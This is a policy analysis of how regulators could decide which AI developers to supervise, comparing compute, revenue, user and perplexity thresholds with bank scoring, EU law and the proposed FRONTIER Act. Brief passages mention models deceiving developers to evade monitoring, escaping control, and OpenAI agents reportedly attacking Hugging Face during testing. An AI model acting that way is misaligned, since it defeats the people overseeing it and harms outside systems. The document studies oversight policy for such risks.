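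Annualized revenue is a company's sales over some recent period, projected over a full year. If monthly sales climb steadily from $2 billion to $4 billion over twelve months, the annualized figure based on the last month is $48 billion, but the company has taken in about $36 billion. A threshold based on annualized revenue would catch a fast-growing developer sooner, but it would also let one unusually good month decide the developer's status. Mills notes that investors in public markets prefer actual revenue, and a supervisor who has to defend a designation in court probably would too.

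### Users

The number of users is the most direct measure of reach, and Europe already uses it to identify very large online platforms that must follow stricter rules. Toner and Fist list a similar test among the criteria that could supplement compute. But using this measure requires deciding who counts as a user and over what period.

OpenAI usually publishes weekly user figures for ChatGPT, whereas Alphabet publishes monthly ones for its Gemini app. A monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly count of the same product, and often much higher. If 600 million people use a chatbot every week and another 400 million use it once a month, spread evenly over four weeks, it has 700 million weekly users and a billion monthly users. It would pass a threshold of 800 million only if users were counted monthly. Only the developer can see the underlying records, and even it may struggle to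 tell whether two accounts belong to one person.

Business customers are a bigger problem for user counts. In spring 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion and that 80% of it came from businesses spending more than $1 million a year each. There were just over 1,000 of them, twice as many as two months before. That is a tiny number beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users, yet these businesses paid Anthropic at a rate of about $24 billion a year, and some presumably use its models to serve millions of their own customers.

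OpenAI is a similar case. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimated that OpenAI's coding and work products had 20 million weekly users in August 2026. That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, but businesses accounted for more than half of OpenAI's revenue.

Much of this use is automated. A company's software sends requests directly to the model, and an agent may send thousands of them to finish one task. A supervisor could count these requests, or the tokens that the model reads and writes. Developers already record both because they charge by the token, so these counts would be easier to audit than a count of people. But they are also easier to distort, because a wordy model uses more tokens than a terse one for the same work, and a developer can bundle ten requests into one. Neither count includes use of open-weight models running on other companies' servers.

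As AI agents do more of the work, the number of people using a developer's models will be a weaker measure of how much depends on that developer. The most useful measure of the risk from service failures may be the number of hospitals, banks, power companies and public agencies that could not operate normally for a day without a given developer's models. No one publishes this figure, but a supervisor could collect it by asking those organisations, which have no reason to hide the answer.

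### Capability

Compute and spending are stand-ins for what a model can do. A law could instead measure ability directly, for example by covering any developer whose model shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers do not yet agree on how to detect such properties, which tend to emerge in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess. The rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, since finding one would bring them under the law.

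A general measure of ability avoids that trap, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict, using a quantity called perplexity:

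Loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)
Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI publishes its models' loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose from about 37% for the first model to about 47% for the last. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

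On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on this idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

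They want a speed limit for the whole industry, but a supervisor could also use perplexity to decide which developers to watch. Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, while the compute figure falls. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity for this reason.

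Comparing two developers is much harder. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test without that code, and if OpenAI published it, future models might train on it, which would make the test worthless. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. At present, a supervisor can use perplexity to see how fast one developer is improving, but not which of two developers is ahead, which is a serious defect in a measure used for designation.

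Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures behind the objection. The index in the right-hand column is Anthropic's measure of overall capability:

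| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Perplexity would therefore have failed on the same reasoning models that fell below the compute thresholds.

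According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Anthropic would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These measures would be closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access to the company and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. An official supervisor could do better,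 since bank examiners routinely see confidential material they never publish. Even then, the supervisor could remain uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

### Using several measures together

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It contrasts thresholds based on compute, measured in operations, with thresholds based on downstream impact, measured in users, and advises lawmakers to start from what they want the policy to achieve. Under that advice, a duty to test for help with weapons would be based on compute or capability, and a duty to report outages would be based on users. The report also says lawmakers should be able to replace a measure as well as update the number. OpenAI's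 models improved enormously over three years in which their pretraining hardly improved, which is a good argument for that power.

Even for a single duty, two measures can be better than one if they miss different developers. Suppose a compute threshold misses one in five of the developers that a supervisor ought to watch, and a spending threshold also misses one in five. If the misses were unrelated, only one developer in 25 would escape both. But a developer that has found a cheap way to train will probably fall below both thresholds, so adding the second achieves little. A count of dependent businesses misses different developers, such as a laboratory with a powerful model and no customers. Pairing that count with compute or capability would therefore miss fewer developers than pairing compute with spending.

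The law also has to specify whether a developer must cross one threshold or all of them. If one is enough, fewer dangerous developers escape supervision, but more harmless ones take up supervisors' time. If all are required, the list of supervised developers stays short, and a developer can leave it by falling below any one threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for either version and also suggest a hybrid, in which a single model above a compute or cost threshold brings the whole company under supervision, including its security and its internal use of AI. Toner and Fist describe another choice, between a narrow main threshold with extra criteria that bring in more models and a broad one from which companies can earn an exemption.

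Several measures are also harder to manipulate than one. A developer that leaves the generation of synthetic data out of its compute total still has to pay for the chips it used, and one that records only its own share of partner sales as revenue still has the same number of customers.

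## Designating a developer by line, score or judgement

Once legislators have chosen what to measure, they must decide how to use the measurements to select which developers to supervise. They can draw a line and cover every developer above it. They can score developers against one another and cover those with the highest scores. Or they can leave the decision to officials, who weigh the evidence and give reasons. Bank supervisors have relied on scores for more than a decade, American officials have tried judgement with insurers, and the EU's AI Act combines a line with official discretion.

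### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, designed the method behind the annual G-SIB list. Under its current rules, set out in *Global systemically important banks*, the sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. Each bank in the sample reports 13 figures in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score.

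| Category | What the bank reports | Why it matters if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Other banks cannot quickly take over a very large business |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | More countries have to coordinate, and losses spread further |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms; securities issued | Losses pass to other firms through contracts |
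| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume | Customers struggle to find another provider |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | Winding up the bank takes longer and costs more |

For each figure, the committee works out the bank's share of the sample's total and expresses it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

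Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

The sample's exposures totalled €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with €3.37 trillion of exposures had 3% of the total, so it scored 300 for size. The committee averages the figures within each category, giving half weight to underwriting and trading volume, then averages the five categories.

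Take an invented bank that scores 300 for size, 400 for cross-border activity, 350 for interconnectedness, 450 for complexity and 800 for substitutability. The committee counts no more than 500 points for substitutability, so the overall score is:

(300 + 400 + 350 + 450 + 500) ÷ 5 = 400

A bank with 130 points or more is a G-SIB. Its extra capital, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, depends on which 100-point band, or bucket, it falls into:

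| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 (empty) | 3.5% |

The invented bank needs an extra 2.0%. Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 460 and need 2.5%. The committee adopted the cap after finding in 2013 that the category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. It planned to look for a better method that would let it drop the cap, but the cap is still in the rules. JPMorgan had benefited for ten years in a row, according to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, which attributes this to a stalled review. The cap is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI, because one of the main reasons to worry about a large developer is that it would be hard to replace.

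The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is, so a careful bank and a reckless one with identical figures get identical scores. The committee chose this deliberately, and it makes designation much easier to defend because nobody has to predict a collapse. The same choice would suit AI developers, since there is hardly any record of failures to use in estimating how likely one is.

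Officials can override the score only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence about the bank's impact. The committee is also wary of supervisors who favour their own banks, so a home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it. A foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise the requirement than to lower it.

The 2026 list shows that the method ranks banks on more than size. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 第一财经, says that BNP Paribas moved up to the third bucket, Japan's MUFG moved down to the first, and the complexity figures changed the scores most. It adds that size has mattered less to the results in recent years.

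### Shrinking for the last day of the year

Most of the 13 figures have described a bank's position at the end of its financial year. A bank could therefore lower its score by shrinking in December and growing back in January, a practice called window-dressing.

A small change in a bank's score can reduce the capital it needs by billions of euros. Suppose a bank has derivatives contracts with a face value of €40 trillion, out of €716 trillion for the whole sample. These contracts add about 37 points to its overall score. If the bank cuts them to €36 trillion for the year-end, they add about 34. If its score was 332, it would drop to about 328, which would put the bank in a lower bucket and reduce its extra capital requirement from 2.0% to 1.5%. With €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €5 billion less capital for the whole period that the score covers.

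Banks' derivatives shrink at the end of the year, but this might happen even without the G-SIB framework because markets are quiet. Researchers separated the two explanations with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in behaviour among those a policy affects with the change among others over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a slow December, cancels out. They attributed around half of the year-end contraction in the face value of derivatives to the framework, which was about €30 trillion, or 5% of global activity, each year.

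Banks dispute how much this proves. The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, replied that the evidence showed window-dressing in only one of the 13 indicators, and in only three of the six years from 2016 to 2021. Three other industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, also denied that the evidence was robust. All four represent banks that would face more reporting, but the point about the single indicator is fair. Banks can often cancel offsetting derivatives at little cost, while selling a loan book for a few weeks is much harder. The finding is therefore good evidence that banks manipulate figures that are easy to change.

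The Basel Committee agreed with the researchers. In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), it called window-dressing "unacceptable" and warned that the practice can disrupt financial markets. It proposed replacing the year-end figures with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing and opened a consultation on the wider scoring method. The final text came more than two and a half years after the proposal, although the remedy was fairly obvious.

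A regime for AI developers could avoid most of this trouble from the start by measuring total spending or compute over a year, which is hard to disguise by cutting back in December. A developer could easily reduce a count of users on one day, for example by suspending a free service that week, so supervisors would want an average.

### Scoring five AI developers

This example applies the Basel method to five invented AI developers, using four figures, each with a weight of 25%. Research compute is a proxy for the harm from a safety failure. Two figures are proxies for the harm from a service failure: the developer's number of users, and the number of hospitals, banks and other critical organisations that could not operate normally without its models. The fourth, the developer's debts and purchase commitments, is a proxy for how much other companies could lose if it failed financially.

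Score = average of the developer's four shares × 10,000

| Developer | Research compute (10^26 operations a year) | Dependent critical organisations | Monthly users (millions) | Debts and commitments ($bn) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Birch | 30 | 450 | 300 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Cedar | 20 | 150 | 600 | 100 | 2,125 |
| Dogwood | 8 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 725 |
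| Elm | 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 150 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** | **2,000** | **500** | **10,000** |

Alder has 40% of the compute, 30% of the dependent organisations, 50% of the users and 40% of the debts. The average is 40%, which gives 4,000 points. The ranking looks sensible, and it reflects dependence that a count of users would hide. Cedar has twice as many users as Birch, but Birch ranks higher because three times as many critical organisations depend on it.

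Under the banks' cut-off of 130, all five developers would be systemically important, including Elm, which has 1% of the users. Shares always add up to 10,000 points, so the average score depends only on the number of firms. It is about 133 for 75 banks and 2,000 for five developers. A legislator could raise the cut-off to 1,000, which would leave Alder, Birch and Cedar on the list, but with so few firms, choosing a cut-off is nearly the same as naming the companies.

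A more serious flaw is that the score does not rise when the whole sector grows. If all five developers used ten times as much compute next year and had ten times as many dependent organisations, users and debts, every score in the table would stay the same. Banking has had a mild version of this problem. The sample's exposures rose by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, from €66.3 trillion to €112.3 trillion, but the committee has not changed the cut-off and buckets it fixed at the end of 2012.

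A developer's score can fall without the developer becoming any safer. If the other four developers doubled in every respect while Alder stayed the same, Alder's score would drop from 4,000 to about 2,525, although just as many hospitals would depend on it. Bank scores are easy to misread for the same reason. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reports that Chinese banks' combined scores overtook American banks' for the first time in 2026, as American scores fell for size and substitutability. A falling score for size means a smaller share of the sample, which can happen to a bank that is growing.

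Because the scores are relative, one company's mistake also changes every other company's score, as the Basel Committee warns banks. The effect is usually tiny in a sample of 75, but if Alder discovers that it has counted many people twice and corrects its users from 1,000 million to 700 million, Cedar's score rises from 2,125 to about 2,257. That could move Cedar into a stricter category.

American banking rules contain a partial remedy. The largest banks calculate a second score that multiplies their figures by fixed amounts, so a bank's growth raises its score even if every other bank grows too. The second score replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term borrowing, and each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting requirements. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks now face higher surcharges at home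 than under the Basel method, though planned Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the gap. Banks have long complained that ordinary economic growth raises the second score.

That complaint would be much stronger in AI. If a supervisor froze the totals in the table and every developer tripled in size each year, Elm would score 4,050 after three years, more than Alder does today. That might be right for service failures, since Elm would support 270 critical organisations. It is less clear for safety failures, because Elm would have reached a level of compute that the frontier passed years before. A supervisor could freeze the totals for dependence and review the figure for compute every year.

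Averaging can also hide a very high figure in one category. A sixth developer with 40% of the sector's research compute but no customers or debts would score only 1,000, barely enough for designation, even if it had the most dangerous model in the world. Banks rarely have such uneven figures. For AI, it would be safer to designate any developer with a very high figure in one category, but that would again require the legislator to draw lines.

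### How an American council lost its list

The United States has tried designating financial companies by judgement. AIG's near-collapse in 2008 had shown that a company outside banking could endanger the financial system, so in 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its other voting members head the federal financial regulators. The council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if it judges that the company's distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its business, could threaten US financial stability.

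Under its 2012 guidance, the council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion of assets that also crossed one of several other lines, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied each one more closely before voting. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital (General Electric's lending arm) and the insurers Prudential and MetLife.

GE Capital chose to shrink. It changed its whole business model to escape the list, according to GlobalCapital, and the council released it in 2016. The system arguably worked well here, since the company became less dangerous to avoid stricter supervision.

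MetLife went to court, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. The judge found that the council had changed its policy without acknowledging and explaining the change, as an agency must. She also found that it had not properly estimated the losses to other firms, and that it should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

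The government appealed, then dropped the appeal after Donald Trump became president. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. No company was on the list in January 2024, when Dinwoodie described this history to a congressional subcommittee (*Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie*, 2024). Dinwoodie is a lawyer who advises financial companies and had worked at the Treasury under Trump. GlobalCapital argued in an opinion piece after AIG's release that insurers of that size were still too big for any government to let fail, whatever their legal status.

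The council has since rewritten its rules according to who was in power. Dinwoodie compares the guidance it adopted in 2019 with the version that replaced it in November 2023:

| Question | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| When may the council designate a company? | As a last resort, if rules for a whole activity cannot deal with the risk | Whenever appropriate, on an equal footing with its other powers |
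| Must the benefits justify the costs? | Yes | No such requirement |
| Must it consider how likely distress is? | Yes | No |
| What counts as a threat? | Damage to the financial system that *would* severely harm the wider economy | Events that *could* substantially weaken the system's support for the economy |

According to Axios' *Council proposes framework for designating nonbanks' systemic importance*, Janet Yellen, who chaired the council in 2023, said that designating a company under the 2019 process "could take six years to complete". Dinwoodie defends the older approach of regulating risky activities wherever they occur, arguing that the Federal Reserve knows little about industries such as asset management and would neglect its main work if it had to supervise them. Mehta writes that a 2026 proposal would partly undo the 2023 changes, and concludes that even a mature designation regime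 depends on political cycles.

Dinwoodie's argument has some force for AI. A rule that any company running autonomous agents must isolate them properly would cover small evaluators as well as the largest laboratories. But a rule for an activity does not by itself give inspectors access to a company, and the main argument for designating frontier developers is that regulators need to see what they are doing before they release anything.

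Six years would be far too slow, given that ChatGPT did not exist six years before December 2026. The requirement to estimate the likelihood of distress would also help developers challenge their designation. MetLife belonged to an industry with a long history of claims and insolvencies, but a supervisor who had to show how likely an AI developer was to cause a catastrophe would have almost no such history to use. Legislators who want officials to use their judgement should therefore specify in the statute that the test is impact, and whether costs count.

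The same council has had much less trouble designating financial market utilities, companies that process payments or settle trades for the rest of the industry. It designated eight in July 2012, and all eight were still on the list in January 2024. One likely reason is that their importance is easy to see, since a bank that settles trades through a utility can say exactly what would stop if the utility failed. Legal challenges will probably be less of a problem for AI designations based on documented dependence than for those based on a prediction of disaster.

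### The EU's line, with room for argument

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses that line after about 17 trillion tokens of training. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, as well as compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning.

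Under the Act as adopted, the developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, whereas in the American system the council had to build a case against MetLife before designating it.

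The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII, an appendix to the Act, lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on capability tests
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
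- its number of registered end users

This combination fixes some weaknesses of using a threshold alone. A small reasoning model with exceptional abilities could enter the category because of its test results. The number of business users is a less helpful measure, because a popular model could easily reach 10,000 of them even if none depended on it.

The developer of a model in the category has to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to individual models, whereas a G-SIB's extra requirements apply to the whole banking group. Mehta points out that the Act largely excludes tools that a laboratory builds purely for its own use. A developer could therefore have several designated models on the market while its most capable system, still in internal use, was barely covered.

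Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) object to the whole approach in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that a line based on compute may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and may include expensive models that hardly anyone uses. They point out that finance researchers have long studied how failures spread through connections between firms. The Act instead defines systemic risk by the abilities of single models.

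They distinguish four ways in which AI could cause systemic harm. One widely used model could fail, several models could fail together, a model could amplify harm inside a large online platform, or institutions such as courts and banks could come to rely on a faulty system. Designating models one at a time directly addresses only the first. To address simultaneous failures, a supervisor would need to compare companies to learn which models share training data, suppliers or weaknesses.

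Hacker and colleagues also criticise the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. They doubt that this fits discrimination or false information on a large scale, which do not require an especially advanced model. Like the Basel scores, the definition is also relative, so a model can fall outside it as the frontier advances while remaining just as able to help an attacker. The 10^25 line has the opposite fault because it is fixed, and like any fixed compute threshold it becomes outdated unless the Commission uses its power to change the number.

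### Designation by number of users

The Digital Services Act, another European law, sets its threshold by number of users. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, which makes it hard for one to pass the threshold unnoticed. A designated service must then assess and reduce four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to children and to people's well-being.

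Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under this law, ordinary failures on an enormous scale count as systemic risks, because the risk does not have to come from an especially advanced system.

ChatGPT shows where the law fits AI badly. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. In late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The difficulty was how to classify ChatGPT, because the law covers platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and search engines. ChatGPT resembles a search engine when it looks something up on the web, but not when it writes a cover letter or gives advice about a divorce. The Commission might therefore designate one feature of ChatGPT and not the rest.

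Like other user counts, this one misses much of the use that comes through a developer's business customers. If a very large platform builds a chatbot into its service, the platform's duties could cover the chatbot, but those duties would fall on the platform, not necessarily on the company that trained the model. User numbers are therefore a reasonable trigger for duties to consumers, such as protecting children, but a poor one for risks that arise through other businesses' use of a model.

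### Asking the firms that would be stranded

Financial regulators measure hidden ties to technology suppliers by collecting information from the suppliers' customers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The registers also list the subcontractors behind important services, so if a bank uses an AI model through a cloud company, its register may show that it depends on both.

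European financial authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how badly a large failure at a supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether they use it for critical work, and how easily those customers could switch. The Basel score covers similar factors, but the authorities can assess them from contracts instead of estimates.

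In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers under DORA. Its 19 names include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The list also includes Bloomberg, whose terminals supply financial data and carry traders' messages. Axios had suggested in 2023 that Bloomberg might be systemically important, noting that a brief outage in 2015 had forced the British government to postpone a sale of debt. America's Financial Stability Oversight Council has power only over financial companies and certain market utilities, so its authority over a data company would have been open to dispute. DORA covers technology suppliers directly.

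Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, but ministers make the final decision. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider the number and type of firms that use the supplier, and how much their essential work depends on it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the test is of little use without a deadline for applying it. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone, and urged it to include major AI and cloud providers.

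Both regimes cover only finance, so neither register would show that a hospital network or an electricity company had come to depend on one developer's model. Extending the registers to other critical industries would be tedious but fairly simple, and it would give supervisors the count of dependent organisations that the invented score needed. It would do very little about safety failures, because the registers record contracts and would not show attackers who misuse a model.

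### Getting on and off the list

For AI developers, a line is the best place to start, because it works quickly and a company can tell in advance whether it will be covered. Officials would also need the power to add a developer below the line and to exempt a harmless one above it. Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on a line alone. It was not a G-SIB, but when it failed in March 2023 the American authorities decided that it was systemically important.

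Designation should take effect even while the developer is contesting it. If a developer can delay supervision by going to court, it will have released several new models by the time a judge rules. Supervisors could demand information and access immediately, and impose the most expensive duties only after the developer has had a hearing. Deadlines for designation decisions would also keep a ministry from putting off an obvious candidate for years.

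Scores are less useful for deciding who belongs on such a short list. Supervisors could still publish the underlying figures every year, as the Basel Committee does for banks, so that outsiders can see how fast the sector is growing and challenge a strange omission from the list.

The conditions for leaving the list should match the reason for being put on it. GE Capital could leave by selling businesses, because the danger came from its size and its ties to other firms. An AI developer on which many hospitals depend could reasonably leave once the hospitals had tested alternatives and could switch within a day. But if officials listed a developer because its models could help someone build a weapon, losing half its customers would not make those models less dangerous.

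## Attaching duties to tiers of developers

A legislator who makes only one list of developers has to give everyone on it the same duties, so a long list is tolerable only if the duties are light. Legislators can avoid this trade-off by sorting developers into tiers, where everyone in a tier has the same duties and each higher tier adds more. The main American proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

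The bill grew out of a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which the two had released in June. That draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill puts the frontier rules in a separate measure (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The top tier was probably a late addition, since Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* lists a "large frontier developer" among the June draft's main terms, but not a very large one.

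The bill is still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and neither had acted on it by early September. In response to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders on 16 September to act on AI legislation at once, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

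### Who is in each tier

The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with compute and then adds two lines based on money:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
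| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover a company's affiliates as well and are repeated on the first day of every month. The spending thresholds average about $333 million and $3.3 billion a year. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but the definition does not mention the cost of serving customers.

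The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer near the threshold could argue for excluding the compute used to generate it.

Obernolte supports tiers because they focus oversight "on the largest developers and most advanced models". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said that not every developer should face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). When officials revise the bill's thresholds, it requires them to aim to cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest.

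The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Because the definition covers only these safety failures, it excludes a developer's bankruptcy or an ordinary outage, even one that cuts off service to many hospitals.

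### What each tier has to do

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially changes how it offers an existing one, for example by publishing the weights. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. But only large developers need a framework, so a smaller one could apparently comply by reporting that it had made no assessments. The bill therefore does not clearly require smaller developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

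The duty to report incidents is firmer. A developer must file a report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that someone has stolen a model's weights, that it has lost control of a model, or that a model has deceived it to get around its monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. These duties cover internal use, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in even though its agents were still in testing.

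Developers in the bottom tier do not have to register. If a start-up trains a powerful model and never releases it, officials may first learn of the model from an incident report.

A large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release or use a model, protects the weights and responds to incidents. It is also legally required to follow the framework, and an outside auditor checks once a year whether it has done so. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. The auditor can see unredacted records, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may limit note-taking.

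A large developer also sends officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. To register, it names its main owners and pays a fee.

A developer can pass the yearly audit by perfectly following a weak framework. A very large developer must therefore also hire an independent, government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This will be very hard to apply, because two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model that speeds up drug research is worth a slightly higher chance of an engineered pandemic.

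The verifier reports to the developer and to officials at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it is fixing any problems, and the verifier has seven more to say whether the fixes are adequate. If new evidence overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. Officials can also order an extra assessment at any time. The penalties apply clearly to a developer that fails to respond, but less clearly to one that responds on time and then leaves the problem unfixed.

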